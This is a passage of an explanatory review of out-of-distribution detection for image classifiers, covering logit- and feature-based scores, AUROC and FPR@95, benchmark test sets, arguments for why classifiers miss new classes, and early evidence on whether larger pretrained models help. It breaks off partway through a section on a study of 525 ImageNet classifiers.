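# Can larger models, more data or combined logit and feature scores fix out-of-distribution detection?

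## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different distribution than the data a model was built for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a photograph of an airplane. The classifier has outputs only for "cat" and "dog", so it labels the airplane as one of them, possibly with high confidence. An OOD detector added to the classifier either accepts the input or flags it. If it flags the airplane, the system can ask a person, use a safe default or decline to answer.

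### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that the system is meant to handle, which the training data represent in practice. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines when a new distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to a reference distribution. For every δ between 0 and 1, some region must hold more than δ of the new distribution's probability mass and an arbitrarily small share of the reference distribution's mass. Loosely, the new inputs fall almost entirely where the reference data almost never do.

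For image classifiers, an image is usually defined as OOD if its class is not among the known ones. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) also requires that no object from a known class appear anywhere in the picture, even in the background. Under a rival definition, called failure detection, an image is OOD whenever the model misclassifies it, so a badly lit cat could be OOD for one classifier and ID for another. Here, OOD refers to images from new classes.

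The literature calls new classes, such as the airplane, a semantic shift. A covariate shift changes how inputs look while the known labels still apply. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In symbols, the distribution of images p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the label given the image, stays the same. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should still be able to label them, and Zhang and colleagues agree that a blurry image of a dog should still be labeled a dog.

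The two shifts can be hard to tell apart. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a hypothetical classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat would then belong to a new labelled class but still fit the classifier's learned category of animals.

Detecting a shift is also a different goal from generalising under it. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its doctors want correct diagnoses from the new images, and a detector that flagged every one of them would be useless. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks so that changes of appearance don't affect the predictions, which makes those predictions poor at detecting such changes. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) makes the same distinction, assigning covariate shift to domain adaptation and domain generalisation,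 and new classes to OOD detection. Some benchmarks test both abilities together by adding covariate-shifted images to the ID side and penalising detectors that reject them. This harder setting is called full-spectrum detection.

Researchers also sort OOD data by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the known data, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated them by the kind of shift. Its near-OOD sets have only new classes, while its far-OOD sets also look different. That works for a small dataset of everyday objects, where photographs of other objects are near and handwritten digits are far. With a thousand diverse known classes, Zhang and colleagues found semantic closeness too ambiguous and grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so the "near" label partly reflects what was hard for detectors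 in 2023.

### From an image to a decision

Most detectors reuse numbers that the classifier computes anyway. The airplane photograph enters the network, and successive layers turn its pixels into a vector of features, *h*. The last layer computes one logit per class from that vector, $z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$, with weights and a bias learned for class *k*. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

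$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the airplane gets a logit of 1 for cat and 5 for dog. Softmax then gives "dog" a probability of 98.2%. A detector reduces the logits or the features to a single score and compares it with a threshold. In the formulas below, a higher score means the input looks more OOD, though many papers use the opposite sign.

Logit-based scores differ in how much of the logit vector they keep. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

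$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

They claimed that OOD inputs tend to get lower probabilities than ID inputs, which is often enough for detection. They did not claim that the probability itself is trustworthy, and their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

With many similar classes the ranking suffers. A network that hesitates between two breeds of dog spreads its probability over both, and MSP drops although the picture is entirely familiar. For this reason Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit, which skips the normalisation:

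$$S_{\text{ML}}(x) = -\max_k z_k$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits at once, through the energy score (here with its temperature parameter set to 1):

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP can't separate the airplane from a real dog whose logits are 6 and 10. The gap between the logits is 4 for both images, and MSP is 98.2% for both. The maximum logit is 5 for the airplane and 10 for the dog, and the energies are about −5.02 and −10.02. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind, from a network trained on the ten object classes of CIFAR-10. An ID image and a photographed house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Energy is still a standard component of detection scores. *TriScore* (2026) combines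 it with other signals, after subtracting from each logit its average on ID data, because some classes get large logits whatever the input.

Feature-based scores bypass the logits. The best-known one comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They average the features of the training images in each class *c* to get a mean $\mu_c$, then pool the deviations from those means into one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

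$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the ID features vary little. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) subtract a second Mahalanobis distance, measured to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class. The resulting relative Mahalanobis distance largely cancels the contribution of directions that don't help distinguish the classes, which would otherwise outweigh the informative ones.

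No single score is best in every setting. Lee and colleagues report that the plain Mahalanobis score beat MSP when a CIFAR-10 network had to reject images of house numbers. Huang and Li (2021) found in *MOS* that, on a network with a thousand classes, the same score did far worse than MSP on average, and worse than chance on photographs of plants.

The threshold is usually chosen using ID data alone, so that a fixed share of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes. The operator therefore knows what share of ID inputs the system will reject, but not what share of OOD inputs it will accept.

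### Two numbers for one detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, so AUROC covers all thresholds. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

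Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0,1), on ID inputs and N(2,1) on OOD inputs. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For FPR@95, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is 1.645. The share of OOD scores below it is Φ(1.645 − 2) ≈ 0.36, so the detector accepts more than a third of OOD inputs despite its high AUROC.

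Detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR@95. If the ID scores stay the same but the OOD scores are more spread out, with mean 3.16 and standard deviation 2, AUROC is again 0.92 but FPR@95 falls to 22%. With mean 1.58 and standard deviation 0.5, AUROC is still 0.92 and FPR@95 rises to 55%. The two metrics can also rank real detectors differently. On texture images, Huang and Li measured an AUROC of 0.745 for MSP and 0.721 for Mahalanobis distance, which puts MSP slightly ahead, but at the 95% threshold MSP accepted 83% of the textures and Mahalanobis distance accepted 52%. AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs overall. FPR@95 measures how many OOD inputs the detector accepts at a threshold someone might actually use, but a detector that does well at that threshold may do poorly at a stricter or looser one.

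FPR@95 has two meanings, depending on which class is treated as positive. The definition above treats ID as positive, as Liu and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC does not change when the roles swap, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, but FPR@95 can change. For the widely spread scores above, it is 22% under one convention and 55% under the other.

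Neither figure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the N(0,1) and N(2,1) detector at its 95% threshold flags about 64 of them and 495 ordinary inputs, so only about one in nine flagged inputs is OOD.

### The recurring test sets

Most of the evidence on scaling and on combined scores comes from a few image collections. The usual ID data is ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of objects and animals. Those classes come from the much larger ImageNet-21K, and several OOD sets draw on its other classes. One of these sets, SSB-hard, goes back to *Open-Set Recognition*, where Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) picked classes because they were close in meaning to the known ones.

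| Test set | ID data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-1K | 31,807 images in 637 other ImageNet-21K classes, selected by hand as visually distinguishable from the known ones |
| NINCO | ImageNet-1K | 5,879 images in 64 classes, each image checked for known objects |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-1K | About 49,000 images in 980 ImageNet-21K classes close in meaning to the known ones (the OpenOOD v1.5 version) |
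| Textures | ImageNet-1K | 5,640 images of surfaces and patterns |
| iNaturalist | ImageNet-1K | 10,000 photographs from 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet-1K |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100: small images in 100 classes | CIFAR-10: small images in ten other classes |

OpenOOD v1.5 puts NINCO and SSB-hard in its near-OOD group and Textures and iNaturalist in its far-OOD group. ImageNet-OOD and the CIFAR pair also serve as near-OOD tests.

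Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the older OOD test sets and found objects from known ImageNet-1K classes in 41.6% of SSB-hard, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of iNaturalist. For example, an image labelled "striped" may show a zebra, which is a known class. A detector that accepts the image is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. If detectors accepted those SSB-hard images as readily as other ID images, even a perfect detector would have an FPR@95 of about 40% (0.95 × 41.6%). These labelling errors penalise strong models most, since they recognise the stray objects more often. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to address this problem.

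Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to address another problem. When the OOD images come from a different source than the ID images, a detector can score well by reacting to style or framing rather than to the new class. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left their classifier's prediction unchanged but lowered the image's rank under two newer detectors by 38.4% and 39.6%. A good result on Textures is therefore weaker evidence that a detector recognises new classes than the same result on ImageNet-OOD.

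### Three kinds of pretraining

Most of the detectors start from a backbone, a network that has already learned features from a large collection of images. Those features depend on how the backbone was trained.

In supervised pretraining, people have labelled every image and the network learns to predict the label. It learns the features that help separate the labelled classes.

Self-supervised pretraining trains a network without labels, on a task built from the images themselves. For instance, the network has to produce similar features for two differently cropped and recoloured versions of a photograph. Meta trained its DINOv2 family of models in this general way.

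Image-text pretraining trains two networks on pictures and their captions from the web. One network encodes the picture and the other encodes the caption, and training brings the encodings of matching pairs close together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. OpenAI's CLIP, the standard example, can compare an image with the written name of any class, even if nobody has trained a classifier for that class.

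After pretraining, a developer can fine-tune the network by training it further on the ID classes, or keep its weights fixed and use it as a frozen backbone. This choice limits which scores can be computed. Ren and colleagues could not compute MSP on frozen backbones that had no classification layer for the ID classes, but they could compute Mahalanobis distance, which needs only features and the labels of the ID training images.

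All of the scores above come from a network trained to tell known classes apart, or from a detector fitted to its features, and that training does not require the network to recognise an airplane. Researchers have proposed two remedies that still rely on such a network. The first is to use larger models pretrained on more data. These models learn more varied features, some of which may separate the airplane from cats and dogs without being trained to do so. The second is a hybrid detector, which combines logits and features in its score because each may catch inputs the other misses.

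## Why can a classifier miss inputs that are plainly new?

A person can see at once that an airplane is neither a cat nor a dog. In a position paper first published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, Li and colleagues argue that a classifier of cats and dogs will not necessarily detect this, however accurate it is. The classifier is trained only on images of cats and dogs, and it learns to predict which of the two an image shows. Out-of-distribution detection instead requires determining whether an image came from a different distribution than the training images.

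Bayes' rule makes the difference explicit. If a fraction π of incoming images is OOD, the probability that image *x* is one of them is

$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{OOD})+(1-\pi)\,p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

A classifier estimates p(y | x, ID), the probability of each label assuming that the image is ID. It does not estimate the probability that the image is ID, so two images can have identical label probabilities and very different probabilities of being OOD.

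Detectors therefore rely on substitutes, either distance from the training features or uncertainty about the label. Both tend to rise on new inputs, so detectors usually beat chance. Li and colleagues base their argument on the cases where these measures don't rise.

### Different images can have the same features

A network has to keep the differences between images that help it assign labels, but it can discard the others. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small, standard image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of the test images correctly. They then showed it images of dogs. Dogs probably share most of the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, perhaps fur or four legs, and nothing in the training had required the network to tell cats from dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features,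 and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

If dogs and cats produce the same distribution of features, any score computed from those features also has the same distribution for both, so it can't tell them apart better than chance. The logits are computed from the features, so the same limit applies to logit-based scores and to scores that combine logits and features.

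Li and colleagues estimated how much of this overlap exists in larger networks. They tested ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-50, and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), which process an image as a sequence of patches. All four were trained on ImageNet-1K. For each network and each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features and measured its AUROC on held-back features. They called this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD data that a real detector would not have in advance. They treated its AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve, and called the shortfall from 1 an irreducible error. On harder sets such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID features from OOD features.

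The oracle's AUROC can also be high when a new class completely overlaps a known one. Suppose the known classes are cats, airplanes and trucks, all equally common and perfectly separated from one another, and the new class, dogs, has exactly the same features as cats. An oracle could then flag everything that looks like a cat. A random dog would rank above every airplane and truck and tie with the cats, so the AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.83. The oracle would still be useless as a detector, because it would reject cats as readily as dogs. With a thousand equally common known classes and one new class that coincides with one of them, the AUROC would be 0.9995. This problem is smaller for a set like ImageNet-OOD, which has 637 new classes. Still, the oracle's error measures overlap with the ID data as a whole, and a new class can be much harder to tell from its nearest known class than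 that figure suggests.

### A useful direction can be swamped

Often the features contain the difference, but the score gives it too little weight. Suppose a network computes 500 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID inputs. OOD inputs shift the first feature by 3 standard deviations and leave the other 499 unchanged. With a single known class, the Mahalanobis distance defined in the first section is the sum of the squared features.

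Take the first feature alone. Call its value *X* on a random ID input and *Y* on a random OOD input, so that *X* follows N(0,1) and *Y* follows N(3,1). The AUROC is the probability that Y² exceeds X². Since Y² − X² = (Y − X)(Y + X), this happens when the two factors have the same sign. They are independent, and both have mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}\right)^2+\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}\right)^2\approx 0.97$$

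Now add the other 499 features. On ID inputs the squared distance has mean 500 and variance 1,000. On OOD inputs the shift adds 3² = 9 to the mean, which becomes 509, and the variance becomes 1,036. The difference between a random OOD distance and a random ID distance then has mean 9 and standard deviation √2,036 ≈ 45. With this many features it is close to normally distributed, so

$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{9}{45.1}\right)\approx 0.58$$

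At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the detector accepts about 15% of OOD inputs if it uses only the first feature, and about 91% if it uses all 500. The other 499 features don't help distinguish ID from OOD inputs, and their random variation makes the shift in the first feature hard to detect. The shift would have to grow to roughly nine and a half standard deviations for the distance over all 500 features to bring the rate down to 15%.

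Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They split the Mahalanobis distance into one term per principal direction of the ID features:

$$\sum_{d} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is the input's deviation from the class mean along direction *d*, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the ID features along it. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly further from the class mean than ID images along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the remaining directions they were, on average, no further from it than ID images. The sum over all directions gave an AUROC of 0.75.

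Their relative Mahalanobis distance, which largely cancels the directions in which the known classes don't differ, raised this to 0.81. In a simulation where one feature separated both the known classes and the OOD inputs, the correction raised AUROC from 0.83 to 1. But it depends on new classes differing from known ones in the directions that separate the known classes from each other. The 500-feature example has only one known class, so the Gaussian for that class is identical to the Gaussian for all the data, and the relative distance is zero for every input.

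Using fewer dimensions alone isn't enough. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tested whether high dimensionality explained why Mahalanobis distance did badly on chest X-rays, where the chosen layer had about 400,000 activations. Pooling the activations before computing the distance did not improve detection. Pooling shrinks the representation regardless of which parts separate ID from OOD inputs.

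#### Choosing the directions with the answer in hand

Li and colleagues measured how much choosing better directions could improve detection. They ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, on ID and OOD features together. They then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC.

This choice also uses oracle information, because the OOD features help determine the components. In the 500-feature example, mixing equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs gives the shifted feature a variance of 1 + 9/4 = 3.25, while every other feature has variance 1, so PCA would put the shifted feature first. On ID data alone, all 500 features have variance 1, so variance doesn't distinguish the shifted feature from the others.

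Across the four ImageNet networks, choosing the components this way raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. Li and colleagues use this result and the linear oracle to divide up the detector's error. For example, if Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.80, the version with chosen components reaches 0.91 and the linear oracle reaches 0.95, there are 20 points of error to explain. The 11 points gained by choosing components are attributed to irrelevant features, the 5 points that remain even with the oracle to indistinguishable features, and the other 4 to other causes. For the two vision transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear oracle. The relative distance, which uses only ID data, gave these two models little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

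#### Why the choice doesn't carry over

Directions chosen using one OOD dataset can make detection worse on others. Li and colleagues tested this with ViT-S/16. Using the top 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. The same thing happens in the toy example. If a second OOD set shifts feature 2, a detector that kept only feature 1 has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that set, compared with 0.58 for a detector that uses all the features.

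Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested this more broadly, on 11 ImageNet networks and 6 architectures trained on CIFAR-100. They fitted a detector to ID features and half of one OOD set, and tested it on the other half. Then they fitted the same kind of detector to the remaining OOD sets and tested it on the same held-out half. For comparison, they used their own score, VarRatio, which needs no OOD data. It divides the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class by the variance of the distances to all the classes.

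| AUROC | ImageNet-1K, fitted on the same OOD set | ImageNet-1K, fitted on other OOD sets | CIFAR-100, fitted on the same OOD set | CIFAR-100, fitted on other OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.745 |
| VarRatio (no OOD data) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit beat VarRatio by almost 10 points when Lee and Kang tested it on the same OOD set they had fitted it on, but by only about 2.5 points on a new OOD set. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than VarRatio on a new set. The drop was larger at the 95% threshold. On ImageNet, the linear fit accepted 5% of OOD images from the set it was fitted on and 35% from a new set. On CIFAR-100, the share rose from 26% to 80%.

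They also give a geometric account of the loss. After rescaling the features so that the ID covariance is the identity, let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the ID mean to the mean of OOD set *t*. The best linear score for that set points along $\Delta_t$. A score fitted on the other sets points along their average displacement instead, at some angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$. The separation between the ID and OOD scores, measured in standard deviations, then falls by

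$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

If all OOD sets lay in the same direction from the ID data, the angle would be zero and there would be no loss. For fits that use the features directly, the average cosine was between 0.41 and 0.49, an angle of 60 degrees or more. This formula predicted the order of the measured losses almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on the ImageNet networks.

Much of what such a fit learns seems to be which known classes an OOD set resembles, as in flagging everything that looks like a cat. Lee and Kang fitted a linear score to each input's distances from all the classes, once in class order and once sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each belongs to. On ImageNet, moving to a new OOD set lowered AUROC by 8.3 points for the class-ordered version and 3.1 for the sorted version. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 16.8 and 6.8 points.

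### Being unsure of the label is something else

Logit-based scores avoid having to weight hundreds of directions because they use only the information the classifier uses to assign labels. They fail when an ID image is hard to label or an OOD image is easy to label.

Ambiguous ID images are common in ImageNet. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, which are all ImageNet classes, but the dataset gives the picture only one label. A good classifier should divide its probability among the classes present. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find images to which several labels apply. Across the four ImageNet networks and the largest DINOv2 model, these images had much higher average uncertainty than other ID images. When the team used only this subset as the ID test set, logit-based scores separated it from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.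 The team chose the subset because it was hard, so the figure doesn't describe the average ID image. But it shows that the scores poorly separate pictures of several known objects from pictures of something new. Better training wouldn't help, because the uncertainty about the label is justified.

OOD images that get confident labels are the opposite case. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a very small network, to separate automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, with confidence that overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. The arithmetic of softmax explains how this can happen. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits,

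$$z_1-z_2=(w_1-w_2)^\top h+b_1-b_2$$

The classifier uses only the component of the features along a single direction, $w_1-w_2$. A dog whose features lie far along that direction gets a confident label, however unusual they are in every other direction.

Larger networks make the same error. For the "Striped" class of Textures, every logit-based score tested did about as well as chance. Known objects in the test images, such as a zebra in a "striped" picture, may partly explain this result. But across 14 networks and three OOD sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist), MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the 95% threshold, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy scores each averaged over 60%. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, MSP accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD, 66% of Textures and 70% of iNaturalist.

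Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, which its developers had trained on a dataset called Multi-NLI. Each item pairs two sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of ID test items. At the 95% threshold, four logit-based scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of items from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. They accepted between 82.6% and 88.4% of items from QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles. (These are the values in the paper's appendix table. Its main text gives a higher figure for QNLI.)

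A score that ignored the input would accept 95%, so on SNLI these scores were no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs only in the kind of text. This makes it a covariate shift, which a detector meant to find new classes ought to accept. QNLI is the better test because its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, which the three labels don't properly fit. The scores did slightly better there, but still accepted more than four items in five.

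Label uncertainty is still the right thing to measure when the goal is to catch misclassified images, one of the purposes for which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* goes further and proposes that detectors should check a system while it runs instead of looking for new classes. Such a check could reasonably reject the crowded photograph of a desk, since the predicted label may well be wrong. But the airplane that the classifier confidently labels "dog" is just as dangerous when detectors are used this way.

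### How irreducible is the error?

For a fixed set of features, some error is unavoidable. If p(h) is the density of ID features and q(h) the density of OOD features, no score computed from the features can have a higher AUROC than the ratio q(h)/p(h), and even this ideal score can't fully separate ID from OOD inputs where the two densities overlap. But the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible comes from a linear classifier, which only approximates the ideal score.

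The approximation can be poor. Suppose a single feature has known classes centred at −3 and +3 and a new class centred at 0, all with standard deviation 1. A linear score can only rank inputs from left to right or from right to left, so by symmetry its AUROC is 0.5. Using the distance to the nearest known class centre as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.93. Mahalanobis distance is a nonlinear score of this kind, so in principle it could beat the oracle meant to bound it.

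In practice, the restriction to linear scores may not matter much. In Lee and Kang's comparison, replacing the linear fit with a network of two hidden layers raised the AUROC on ImageNet only from 0.989 to 0.991, and the network did slightly worse than the linear fit on CIFAR-100. With hundreds or thousands of features, a linear score has many ways to separate two groups. This result may not hold for Li and colleagues' oracle, because Lee and Kang used mostly different networks, normalised the features first and did not test ImageNet-OOD.

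The oracle also uses only the last layer before the classifier, and earlier layers may hold information that the last one has lost. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that intermediate layers contained richer information than the last layer for labelling images under a shift, and that nonlinear classifiers extracted more of it than linear ones. Its experiments tested generalisation, so they make a similar gain in detection plausible but don't demonstrate it.

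Li and colleagues say that nobody can fully identify irrelevant features without OOD data, but there are partial fixes that need only ID data. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes two vision transformers of similar quality, where plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of NINCO on one and 31.3% on the other at the 95% threshold. It traces much of this variation to the length of the feature vectors, which differs between images for reasons mostly unrelated to novelty, and corrects for it by scaling every vector to length 1. In Lee and Kang's tests on ImageNet, this version averaged an AUROC of 0.873, and VarRatio raised that to 0.891. Li and colleagues found that gradually replacing the covariance matrix with the identity, so that directions with large variance count for more, steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD on a ResNet-50.

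So the linear oracle may set the limit on detection too low, since a better score, an earlier layer or more training examples for the oracle might beat it. But it also overstates what ordinary detectors can achieve, because it is trained for the OOD set it will face. Lee and Kang's results suggest that most of its lead over those detectors comes from this advantage. For a detector that has to handle unfamiliar OOD data, the 0.917 in their table is a more realistic target than the 0.989. On this point, their evidence strengthens Li and colleagues' pessimism.

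Few papers have answered the argument directly. Balachandran (2026) discusses it by name in *Decodable but Not Detectable* and calls his own findings complementary. Across 19 test settings with images, text and documents, a linear oracle recovered the OOD signal with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without OOD data matched it. The gap was smaller when he held out forms from a document classifier, where Mahalanobis distance reached 0.914 and the oracle 0.967. It was much larger for a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the oracle 0.882.

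Balachandran also warns that a failure of this sort can come from the test itself. A detector had scored 0.326, far below chance, at recognising memos as OOD, while the oracle separated them perfectly. But memos were among the classes in the training data, so the detector was right to score them as familiar. After he removed them and retrained the classifier, the same detector scored 0.911. A large gap between oracle and detector is therefore weak evidence of a fundamental limit until someone has checked that the "new" class was absent from the training data.

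The most important qualification is that a network's features can change. Ren and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and got an AUROC of 0.672. After they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, the same score reached 0.944. They suspect that fine-tuning removed features that didn't help distinguish the classes. If so, it reduced the swamping more than the overlap. The overlap also depends on the network. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's error shrinks slowly as networks and their training data grow.

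## How much do larger pretrained models improve detection?

The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. ImageNet-21K has thousands of classes, including many dog breeds, so a network pretrained on it has to learn to tell dogs from cats before it is used for the three-class task. A detector that uses this network's features can then pick out the dogs, even though dogs are not an ID class. The main argument for scale is that broad pretraining can teach distinctions the ID labels don't require, and a larger network can hold more of them.

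Li and colleagues doubt that scale can correct the mismatch between classification and detection, but they agree that more diverse data and greater capacity help models learn features that separate OOD from ID inputs, and that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection.

Extra features can help even a detector that doesn't know which of them are useful. Take the earlier example of independent features with variance 1, and let λ be the sum of the squared shifts that a new class causes. With *d* features, the difference between a random OOD distance and a random ID distance has mean λ and variance 4(d + λ), so Mahalanobis distance has

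$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{2\sqrt{d+\lambda}}\right)$$

If one feature in 500 shifts by 3 standard deviations, λ is 9 and the AUROC is 0.58, as before. If five features shift by that much, λ is 45 and the AUROC is 0.83. With ten, the AUROC is 0.97. But a larger network can also do worse. If λ stays at 45 while the number of features doubles to 1,000, the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.76, because the added features contribute only noise.

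### The first large gains

*Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of scale that enlarged the ID task rather than the pretraining. It compared detectors on ImageNet-1K and on Places-434, which has 434 scene classes. Training methods designed to separate known from unknown classes in feature space helped less on these datasets than on small ones, and did not considerably outperform ordinary classifier training.

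Pretraining brought a much larger gain. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. This raised the best AUROC on this test from about 0.85 to 0.96. If ID and OOD scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, this would cut the share of OOD images accepted, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, from about 57% to 20%.

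| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| BiT R101x3 | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4% | 0.953 | 0.902 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| ResNet-50 combined with ViT-B/16 | 91.7% | 0.962 | 0.921 |

BiT is a family of pretrained ResNets, and MLP-Mixer is an architecture without attention or convolutions. All five networks were pretrained on the same dataset, yet the smaller BiT did worse than the earlier record. The larger BiT scored 8 points higher than the smaller one but still trailed ViT-B/16 by more than 5 points, even though the larger BiT had slightly higher classification accuracy. When Fort and colleagues swapped the datasets, making CIFAR-10 ID, the larger BiT did about one point worse than the smaller one.

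The three researchers also tried the task themselves, picking out CIFAR-10 images from a random mixture, and estimated their own AUROC at 0.96. They don't claim this is the best a person could do, but it suggests that some of the remaining error comes from tiny, ambiguous pictures.

One proposed explanation is that pretraining makes classifiers less prone to shortcut learning, which means relying on any features that are enough to predict the training labels. The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the earlier record came from a different kind of model. ImageNet-21K also covers everyday objects like those in CIFAR-10, so the network may already have learned about the classes that are supposed to be new to it.

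The approach also improved detection outside vision. On a genomics benchmark, Fort and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77 with a transformer pretrained without labels. That is a similar gain in points, but the detector is still weak.

### Evidence from 525 classifiers

*A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 525 public ImageNet-1K classifiers, mainly using MSP. The OOD images came from ImageNet-21K, excluding the known classes and any class that contained a known class or belonged to one. For example, "bear" was excluded because "brown bear" is a known class.

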